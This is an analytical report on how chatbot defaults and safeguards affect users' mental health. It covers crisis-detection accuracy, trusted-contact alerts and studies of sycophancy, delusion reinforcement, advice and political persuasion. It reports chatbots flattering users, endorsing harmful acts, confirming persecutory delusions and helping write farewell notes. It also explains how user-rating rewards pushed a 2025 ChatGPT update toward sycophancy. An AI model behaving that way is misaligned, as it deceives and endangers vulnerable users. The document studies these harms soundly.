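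Diabetes is an intermediate case. *Effectiveness of Community-Wide and Individual High-Risk Strategies to Prevent Diabetes* (Manuel, Rosella and colleagues, 2013) modeled 8.2 million adults in Ontario, of whom 4.7 percent would develop diabetes within five years. Among the tenth at highest risk, 17.9 percent would, so they account for about 38 percent of cases, which corresponds to a b of about 1.

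Preventing a tenth of new cases would require cutting everyone's body mass index (weight relative to height) by 3.5 percent, giving diet and exercise counseling to 32 percent of the people at high risk, or giving drugs alone to 65 percent of them. None of these would be easy, since body mass index was still rising in most rich countries and even the best-performing countries had only recently managed to treat half of the people with high blood pressure.

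The decline in heart disease deaths doesn't clearly favor either strategy. Ahmadi and Lanphear (2022), in *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality*, combined 22 studies of why these deaths had fallen in rich countries since 1970. They attributed 48 percent of the decline to reductions in risk factors across the population and 42 percent to medical care. The estimates for the population strategy ranged from 19 to 73 percent, so the difference between 48 and 42 means little.

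### Other shapes of the risk curve

If risk rises in a straight line with exposure, each extra unit adds the same amount of risk, whoever receives it, so total risk depends only on average exposure. A chatbot's risk curve might look like this if every flattering review of a business plan carried the same small chance of leading someone into a bad investment. Removing one such review would then do as much good for a heavy user as for an occasional one. If each standard deviation of exposure adds a fifth of the average risk, lowering everyone's exposure by 0.1 standard deviations prevents 2 percent of cases. Halving the risk of everyone in the top 2.3 percent prevents 1.7 percent, or 1 percent if the company finds only 60 percent of them.

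The result is very different if harm begins only at a threshold. Suppose a chatbot does no harm until people talk to it for so much of the night that they lose sleep, and everyone beyond that point has the same risk of a crisis. If the threshold is two standard deviations above average use, reducing everyone's use by 0.1 standard deviations helps only the people just beyond the threshold, about 1 user in 200, and prevents 21 percent of cases. Halving the risk of everyone above the threshold prevents 50 percent, or 30 percent if the company finds only 60 percent of them.

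Which approach prevents more harm depends on the level of exposure at which harm begins. If harm begins at the average exposure, half of all users are above that level. The small shift then prevents 8 percent of cases, while perfect help for the 2.3 percent of users most at risk prevents only 2 percent.

An S-shaped curve has a similar but softer pattern. It starts flat, climbs steeply and then flattens again. Ahern, Jones and colleagues (2008) simulated targeted treatment and population measures on such a curve. Targeted treatment gave the best value when it went to people at or above the steepest part, and population measures did when they were cheap and reduced exposure by a lot. In their blood pressure example, inexpensive population measures prevented more disease for the money, but some targeted treatments with low cutoffs prevented more cases in total.

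*Distribution of Major Health Risks* makes the same contrast with real exposures. Most of the harm from blood pressure occurs among people whose pressure is only moderately raised, which is a reason not to limit action to people diagnosed with hypertension. But road deaths among young men may be largely due to binge drinking, so measures aimed at binge drinkers may work better than raising alcohol taxes for everyone.

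With a J-shaped curve, both too little and too much of something cause harm, so shifting everyone in one direction makes some people worse off. A user may pursue a hopeless plan if a chatbot constantly flatters them, or drop a good one if it constantly criticizes them. Users of the same chatbot can get different amounts of encouragement because they ask for different things, so making it less encouraging for everyone would help those who hear too much praise and hurt those who already hear too little.

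For example, suppose harm grows with the square of a user's distance from the best level of encouragement, and the best level is half a standard deviation below the average. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations toward less encouragement prevents 7 percent of the harm but raises the risk for about a third of users. If the average user is already at the best level, the shift does slightly more harm than good.

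The Ontario diabetes study considered a similar worry, that lowering everyone's weight might harm people of normal weight. Limiting the reduction to people with a body mass index above 25 made it only modestly less effective, because few of the diabetes cases were in people of normal weight. A chatbot company could look for a similar exemption, such as reducing praise by default but keeping encouragement unchanged when users are being hard on themselves.

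### What the curve might be for chatbots

Nobody knows exactly how risk changes as chatbot use increases. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) suggests that moderate use might be beneficial and extreme use harmful. It compares existing experiments, which mostly measure one task over a short time, to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory.

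It isn't clear which measure of exposure to chatbots should be used to estimate the risk of harm. Time spent with a chatbot is the easiest to measure, but it doesn't seem to predict harm well. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people using a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the two groups differ, but they don't suggest that symptoms rise steeply among the most frequent users. The survey also can't establish whether AI use made people depressed or depressed people turned to AI.

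*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms, but using it to find information was associated with slightly fewer symptoms and using it for companionship with slightly more. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), how intensely people used companion chatbots didn't directly predict their later well-being. But *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that the association between using a chatbot mainly for companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who used it more intensely. Risk could therefore rise steeply with use among people seeking companionship but hardly at all among people looking up recipes, and averaging over both groups would hide the steep rise.

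In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was no larger for people who normally spent more time with AI each day, but it was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts.

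If the same is true of more serious harm, a program aimed at the heaviest daily users would prevent little more harm than one aimed at users chosen at random. The result isn't strong enough to settle that. Participants reported their own daily use, and errors in those reports can hide a real link between use and harm, as can happen in studies that rely on single blood pressure readings. Everyone in the experiment also used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so it can't show what happens at lower levels of use. People who opened accounts early may differ from later users in other ways too.

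The exposure can also be the chatbot's behavior rather than the time people spend with it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking," meaning warm, personal and apparently invested in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk for four weeks to one of five versions, ranging from −1 (least relationship-seeking) to +1 (most). Users' attachment to the model was strongest at about +0.5 and weaker at +1, where the warmth seems to have put people off.

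Kirk and colleagues placed the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.3 on this scale. Making such a model slightly less relationship-seeking should therefore reduce attachment, but doing the same to a model at +1 could increase it. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and differences in relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional or social health over the four weeks.

Over the experiment's four weeks, 23 percent of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, a possible early sign of dependence. An outcome this common can't be confined to a small group. Even if everyone in the top 2.3 percent developed the pattern, they would make up only a tenth of the cases, and halving their risk would prevent at most 5 percent of cases. A psychotic crisis is much rarer, so a small group could account for most cases. The same default might therefore call for a population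 strategy against dependence and a high-risk strategy against psychosis.

A company that changes a default can also shift exposure much further than a health campaign can. If it halves how often a chatbot flatters people, a user who has 200 conversations a month is spared far more flattery than one who has five, and the company doesn't need to know who the heavy users are. Suppose flattery is the only cause of some harm, and the risk is proportional to the amount a person receives. Halving the flattery then prevents half the cases. If the risk grows with the square of the amount, it prevents three-quarters. In either case, halving the risk for only the top 2.3 percent can't prevent more, because it would prevent at most half the cases even if that group had all of them.

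## How well can a chatbot find and protect the users most at risk?

To give extra help to the users most at risk, a chatbot company has to identify them, mostly from what they type. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from OpenAI and is about ChatGPT.

### The safeguards in use

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm the conversation and suggest a helpline, a professional or someone the user trusts. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, began moving sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. ChatGPT still suggested helplines and breaks in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which also describes a way to alert a friend or relative.

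ChatGPT lets an adult user name one other adult as a trusted contact, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the trusted contact and encourages the user to reach out to them directly. OpenAI aims to have trained reviewers assess the conversation within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the trusted contact gets a short message saying that suicide came up and suggesting that they check in with the user. The message includes no other details from the chat. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that an alert may not reflect what the user is experiencing.

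Only people who sign up get this protection, and many may not know it exists. When a producer set up a new account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT didn't mention the feature. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers.

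Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, said that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. Those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up when a chatbot suggests it.

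If only 5 percent of the people in danger have a trusted contact, even perfect detection can't alert one for the other 95 percent. Whether ChatGPT asks every new user to name someone, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact, is a default choice, and it could easily matter more than a small improvement in the detection software.

Teenagers have separate protections, including alerts that parents can receive about signs of acute distress if they link their account to their teenager's. But *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found these alerts failing. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group, Common Sense Media, tested the product extensively and found failures in five key areas.

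### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of trouble in a given week:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among one billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

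The last column assumes that the percentages haven't changed as ChatGPT has grown. NPR was still relying on the 2025 figures in September 2026. The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

These figures count signs in conversations, not harm that the chatbot caused. Some of these people were presumably ill before they used it, and talking to it may have helped some of them. The figures also leave out anyone who came to harm but wrote nothing that OpenAI's system recognized.

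A weekly share doesn't measure how many people show signs of psychosis or mania over a year. If the same people showed these signs every week, the yearly share would also be 0.07 percent. If they were different people each week, it would be about 3.6 percent.

Even the weekly share is uncertain, because the detection system makes mistakes. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases. If 0.02 percent of users showed real signs of psychosis or mania, a system that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 of everyone else would flag about 0.07 percent of users. OpenAI calls its analysis initial and warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

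### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the 0.07 percent figure is right and a company wants to find those 700,000 people among a billion users. Suppose also, for illustration, that its test catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

The test finds 630,000 people and misses 70,000. But 1 percent of the remaining 999.3 million users is about 10 million, so

share of flags that are right = 630,000 ÷ (630,000 + 9,993,000) ≈ 6%.

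A flag is still informative. It raises the probability that a user shows these signs from 0.07 percent to 6 percent, about 85 times as high. The base rate is so low, though, that a flagged user probably doesn't show them. To make most of its flags right, the company would need to flag far fewer people by mistake:

| Share of other users wrongly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
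|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 39% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 86% |

The table assumes that the test still catches 90 percent of the people at risk, but a stricter test will usually miss more of them.

Judging each message separately makes the problem worse. OpenAI estimated that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 of the test's flags would be right.

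Age estimation, which infers from how someone uses a chatbot whether they are probably a minor, is easier in this respect because minors are much more common than people in a crisis. If 10 percent of users were under 18, about 91 percent of the people flagged by a test with the same accuracy would be minors, but the test would still wrongly flag 9 million adults.

Human reviewers can correct some of the mistakes, but they can't look at everything. If each of the 10.6 million flags took five minutes, the company would need about 22,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

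Review helps a great deal where it is possible. If reviewers confirm 90 percent of the right flags and mistakenly confirm 5 percent of the wrong ones, that leaves 567,000 right flags and about 500,000 wrong ones, so slightly more than half of the confirmed flags are right.

This calculation assumes that reviewers and software make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful because both see only the text. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. People in very different mental states can write similar things. Some patients with disorganized thoughts pose no risk to anyone, and those at highest risk sometimes say the least.

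### What a wrong flag costs

When 6 percent of flags are right, the company wrongly flags about 16 people for each person it finds. Responding to every flag then does more good than harm only if the average benefit to a correctly flagged user is more than about 16 times the average harm to a wrongly flagged one. That ratio depends on how the company responds.

A wrongly flagged user loses a few seconds when a chatbot shows a helpline number. At five seconds each, 10 million such users lose about 14,000 hours in total. If 1 in 1,000 of the correctly flagged users gets help they would otherwise have gone without, that is 630 people helped, with about 22 hours of other users' time spent for each. That seems well worth it, but the 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and people who keep seeing the helpline number for no reason may start to ignore it.

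Moving a conversation to a safer model by mistake does little harm if that model is nearly as good at everything else. For example, a novelist writing about a breakdown might get a more cautious answer than she wanted. A company can send break reminders to everyone who has been chatting for a long time, without having to identify anyone's mental state. But the reminders will reach the right people only if long sessions are a good sign of danger, which is doubtful.

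A mistaken alert to a relative is much more serious because it can frighten the relative and embarrass the user, who may not confide in the chatbot again. If a mistaken alert does a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good, alerts are worthwhile only when more than 1 in 11 flags is right. The test doesn't meet that standard alone, but it easily does when followed by human review. OpenAI also limits the harm by letting users choose the contact in advance and leaving the details of the chat out of the message.

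Sending the police to a user's home would require much greater accuracy. If the company relied on the test alone, officers would go to 16 wrong addresses for every right one.

Ending the conversation could harm even the people whom the company has flagged correctly. Morrin and colleagues compare it to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Patients whose therapy ends prematurely tend to do worse, and callers to crisis lines often improve while they have someone to talk to. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that a particular chatbot rule is harmful. Patients who leave therapy early may already have been doing badly.

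### Whether the chatbot then responds well

Finding people in danger does little for them if the chatbot responds badly. OpenAI itself estimated that its October 2025 improvements reduced undesired responses in real conversations by 65 percent on psychosis and mania, 65 percent on suicide and self-harm, and about 80 percent on emotional reliance, compared with the version of GPT-5 released that August.

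Clinicians who rated replies to especially difficult conversations found smaller improvements, of 39 to 52 percent. They compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so their results don't contradict the company's estimate.

The clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable, compared with the 50 percent expected if each had tossed a coin. A qualified clinician might therefore have defended some of the replies that OpenAI counts as bad. These figures cover only judgments of the chatbot's replies. Whether a user is ill may be harder to judge.

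In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open test it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations and 5,262 weighted criteria for judging a model's replies, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026). The conversations are in 19 languages, and the simulated users include teenagers, adults and caregivers. The test covers ordinary situations as well as high-risk ones and emergencies. This range matters because a model that sent everyone to a helpline might do well on a test of only emergencies.

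Tests by other organizations have had mixed results. In Transluce's simulated conversations, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than earlier models did. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping write a farewell note.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often don't refer people to help. In DistressBench, a test by the company Scale AI, leading models recognized a user's distress but offered no crisis resource in 35 percent of conversations, according to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026). They did this most often in longer conversations, where they tended to offer sympathy instead.

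*K-Bench* (2026) is more favorable, finding that current models can perform "remarkably well" when signs of suicide risk, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse emerge gradually over conversations of up to 20 turns.

The tests use different cases and count different things as failures, so a high failure rate in one doesn't contradict a good result in another. They also score only what the chatbot writes and don't measure what happens to a person afterward.

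In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. When researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested it with simulated users, it triggered suicide-crisis alerts inconsistently, even when the users described specific plans, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*.

### Could anyone have identified the people who came to harm?

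Many of the people who develop delusions while using a chatbot may have no history of psychosis. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61 percent of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical center involved people in their first psychotic episode. A system that used earlier episodes as its only warning sign would have missed them. However, the patients at one center may not be typical, and some of these people may have shown other signs of illness beforehand.

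Some of the cases that reached the news had clear warning signs. Morrin and colleagues describe a 25-year-old man with diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide after more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts over several months. ChatGPT's developer had the boy's messages, but a chatbot company doesn't normally have a user's medical records.

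These cases are known because they ended in deaths. To calculate how well a diagnosis or a pattern of messages predicts such a death, researchers would also need to know how many people with the same warning signs came to no harm. The publicly reported cases don't provide that number.

The clearest signs may also come late. Morrin and colleagues write that clinicians have seen a minority of users drift over days or weeks toward delusions or a suicidal crisis, and that people can deteriorate even when the chatbot writes nothing obviously unsafe. They may sleep badly, withdraw from other people or use the chatbot compulsively. Morrin and colleagues compare focusing on dangerous replies to offering help with drinking only to people who are visibly jaundiced.

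Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose an explanation for this drift. "Folie à deux" is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree, treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more certain, and their next message reflects that. Because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, its next reply supports the suspicion more strongly.

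*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that an analysis of conversations found chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of people with delusions. Two of the psychiatrists who worked with Dohnány have seen similar patterns in British patients with emerging psychosis or mania. But people who are becoming psychotic often grow more certain of their delusions without a chatbot, so neither observation establishes that chatbots made these users worse.

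Dohnány and colleagues also ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in the simulated user increased paranoia in the chatbot's replies, and vice versa. This supports the idea that a chatbot can adapt to a user's paranoia in unhelpful ways. It is weak evidence of how people respond, since no real person took part and the researchers had told the chatbot to adopt particular personalities, some of which reinforced paranoia.

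Dohnány and colleagues expect people with mental health conditions to be at greater risk, partly because people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Isolation adds to the risk by leaving fewer people to question a belief. But the researchers think the basic mechanism applies broadly, so an ordinary user might be affected much more mildly and become a little too sure that a colleague is hostile or that a former partner was entirely to blame.

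That is still a hypothesis. Anthropic looked for distorted beliefs in a study of 1.5 million conversations, but it is hard to tell from a conversation whether someone's beliefs have changed. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots identified 22 types of harm but concluded that the frequency and effects of sycophancy remain unclear.

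If milder drift is common, safeguards for people in crisis will miss most of it. Dohnány and colleagues note that current filters are designed to detect overt danger, such as open talk of suicide, and are relatively insensitive to beliefs that strengthen gradually. A company could instead make its chatbot slower to confirm any user's suspicions. That would protect people with mild drift and the 70,000 people in the screening example whom the test missed.

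## How much does one conversation change a person?

In April 2025, an OpenAI update accidentally made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, and the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's accounts of how the mistake happened don't estimate the update's effect on those users. Evidence on how much a conversation changes people comes mainly from experiments on far smaller groups.

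### How user ratings made ChatGPT more agreeable

OpenAI trains its models with scores that combine several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal helps determine a model's habits.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

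Ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to reward agreement. Suppose a user asks whether she was right to walk out of a family dinner, and the model can write an honest reply or a flattering one. With illustrative scores, the result depends on how much the ratings count:

| Reply | Main signal | User rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
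|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Training favors the honest reply when ratings make up less than 40 percent of the score. Above 40 percent, it favors the flattering reply, even though nobody at the company has decided that ChatGPT should flatter people.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, so they were likely to favor the same flattery that ratings had encouraged in training. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later said that decision was wrong.

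The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the warmer, more relationship-seeking versions of a model 11 points more engaging than the colder versions after the first conversation, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A company that collects ratings mostly from single conversations would overestimate how much people want that warmth in the long run.

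### What agreement does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also responded to 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the person telling the story was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with that person in 51 percent of cases. When users described a harmful act, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on their own work, 47 percent of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the act.

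Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or make other amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with sycophantic replies:

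| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply warm or neutral in tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

For real conflicts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop in willingness was 0.22 to 0.75 points. In letters to the other person, three-quarters of the participants who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received sycophantic ones.

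These are large effects for one short exchange, but they come from comparing two extremes. The experiments had no neutral group, because participants often read neutral replies as agreement. Changing a default would usually have a much smaller effect. Suppose an update makes a chatbot endorse the user in 5 more conversations out of every 100 and disapprove in 5 fewer. The average loss of willingness to make amends would then be

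0.05 × 0.49 ≈ 0.025 points

on the seven-point scale. An experiment with 800 people couldn't detect a difference that small.

Nobody checked whether the participants later apologized. People who are still angry just after a conversation may calm down overnight, and people who intend to apologize may never do it. An apology also isn't always called for. Forum readers had judged who was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but some of the people who described real ones may have been right.

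In the experiment that varied the label, participants were just as easily swayed when they believed a person had written the reply. The added effect of a sycophantic chatbot therefore depends on how much more readily it agrees than users' friends would, and on how often users ask it instead of their friends.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, using a second step to remove validating language from the neutral AI's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person more, or make them worse at seeing that person's point of view, compared with a conversation with the neutral AI.

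The disapproving replies may therefore have caused much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured, by making people more self-critical. This isn't certain, because the two groups of researchers asked different questions. If it is true, a company that only removes flattery will achieve less than one whose chatbot also tells people when they seem to be in the wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find other effects of a single conversation. In an experiment with 592 people, those who had discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic AI expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

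### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Experiments can measure typical reactions to an agreeable chatbot, but they aren't designed to find the rare person who asks it to confirm that the neighbors are spies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models do most of the reading. A small model removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe."

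One study found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations with Claude, or about 1 in 1,300. A conversation counted if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

Sycophantic agreement was the most common cause in conversations that the model rated moderate or severe, and outright invention was rare. In one group of severe cases, users cited mundane events, such as technical glitches, as evidence that someone was persecuting them. Claude called the evidence "CONFIRMED" or a "SMOKING GUN," and many users then described more elaborate plots. This resembles the spiral that Dohnány and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't show what the users would have believed without Claude.

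The 76,000 figure refers to conversations, not people harmed. Some people may have several such conversations in a day, and others may not believe what the chatbot tells them. The researchers measured potential harm because a transcript rarely shows what happens to the user afterward.

Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, for example by acting on it. In 0.018 percent, a user had done something that didn't fit their own values, such as sending a message Claude had written and immediately regretting it. These figures include conversations with only moderate potential for harm, so the 0.048 percent isn't a subset of the 0.076 percent. At 100 million conversations a day, the two rates would correspond to 48,000 and 18,000 conversations.

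Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people who come to regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But the figures could also overstate the harm Claude caused, because some users presumably held the belief already and would have acted on it anyway. The rating model also makes mistakes. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one step of a human's, but on a four-step scale, one step can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe." As with OpenAI's figures on users in a crisis, even occasional mistakes can make up much of a total this small.

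The rate for another chatbot could be quite different, because it depends partly on what people use the chatbot for. About 8 percent of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Software development made up roughly 40 percent of the Claude conversations, while programming, mathematics and data analysis together made up under 5 percent of individual users' requests to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT's overall rate might therefore be higher even if the two models behaved identically.

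Sharma and colleagues separately examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values, and often regretted it, received a thumbs-up much less often than average. User ratings are therefore a poor way for a company to detect falsehoods that users believe, although they can help it find mistakes that users notice.

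However, training on people's preferences doesn't necessarily make this worse. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which replies people will prefer. When they chose the replies it scored highest, the share of distorting replies did not change much.

### Advice and well-being

Many people say they act on what a chatbot tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal issue (their health, career or relationships) or, for comparison, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the personal-issue group said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. Even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse, more than 60 percent said they had followed it.

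These figures are self-reported, and they don't show how many participants would have done the same thing without the chatbot. A man who asks about a sore knee may already be planning to see a doctor. Still, the figures suggest that if changing a default altered the chatbot's advice, many users would act on the new advice.

Getting advice didn't make people feel any better than talking about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower (by 0.09) on a combined measure of well-being. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. There was also no sign of lasting harm. About 6 to 8 percent of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with very similar rates in all the groups.

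The researchers blocked any reply that a separate program rated as harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants (about 1 percent) would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The experiment therefore tested a somewhat safer chatbot than the public was using.

Participants who followed the chatbot's advice had better well-being afterward than those who ignored it, but people who followed advice about their hobbies improved at least as much. The advice itself may not have caused the difference, since people who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

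The same caution applies to evidence that chatbots make people lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The people who used it longest ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than other participants, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. But participants chose how long to talk, and people whose month was going badly may have talked more.

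On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent less time with other people. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so neither change is good evidence that chatbots helped or harmed them. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the change of season could explain the drop in loneliness.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a chatbot through text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Loneliness differed between the groups by only a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot. These comparisons adjust for how long each person talked, and that adjustment could distort them because voice users talked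 longer.

Kirk and colleagues found that warmer versions of their model improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than colder versions did. That advantage shrank over the month and didn't lead to better emotional or social health. After a month of weekday conversations, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but were no worse off than people who had talked to the model only once. The emotional conversations seem to have done people little good, but they probably didn't harm them either.

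The experiments mostly measured how people felt, so they could have missed other benefits of chatbots. Someone who learns that a rash needs treatment, or who finishes a job application, might have a much better year without scoring higher on a mood questionnaire two weeks later. The experiments also tested general-purpose models. Luettgau and colleagues note that researchers don't yet agree on the long-term effectiveness of chatbots designed for mental health support.

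The result for advice does not rule out a lasting gain or loss of 0.03 on the well-being measure, and even a change that small would matter across hundreds of millions of users.

### Political persuasion

Chatbots that try to change people's political opinions have much larger effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The strongest models moved people's agreement with a political statement by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

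The models were most persuasive when they provided a lot of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

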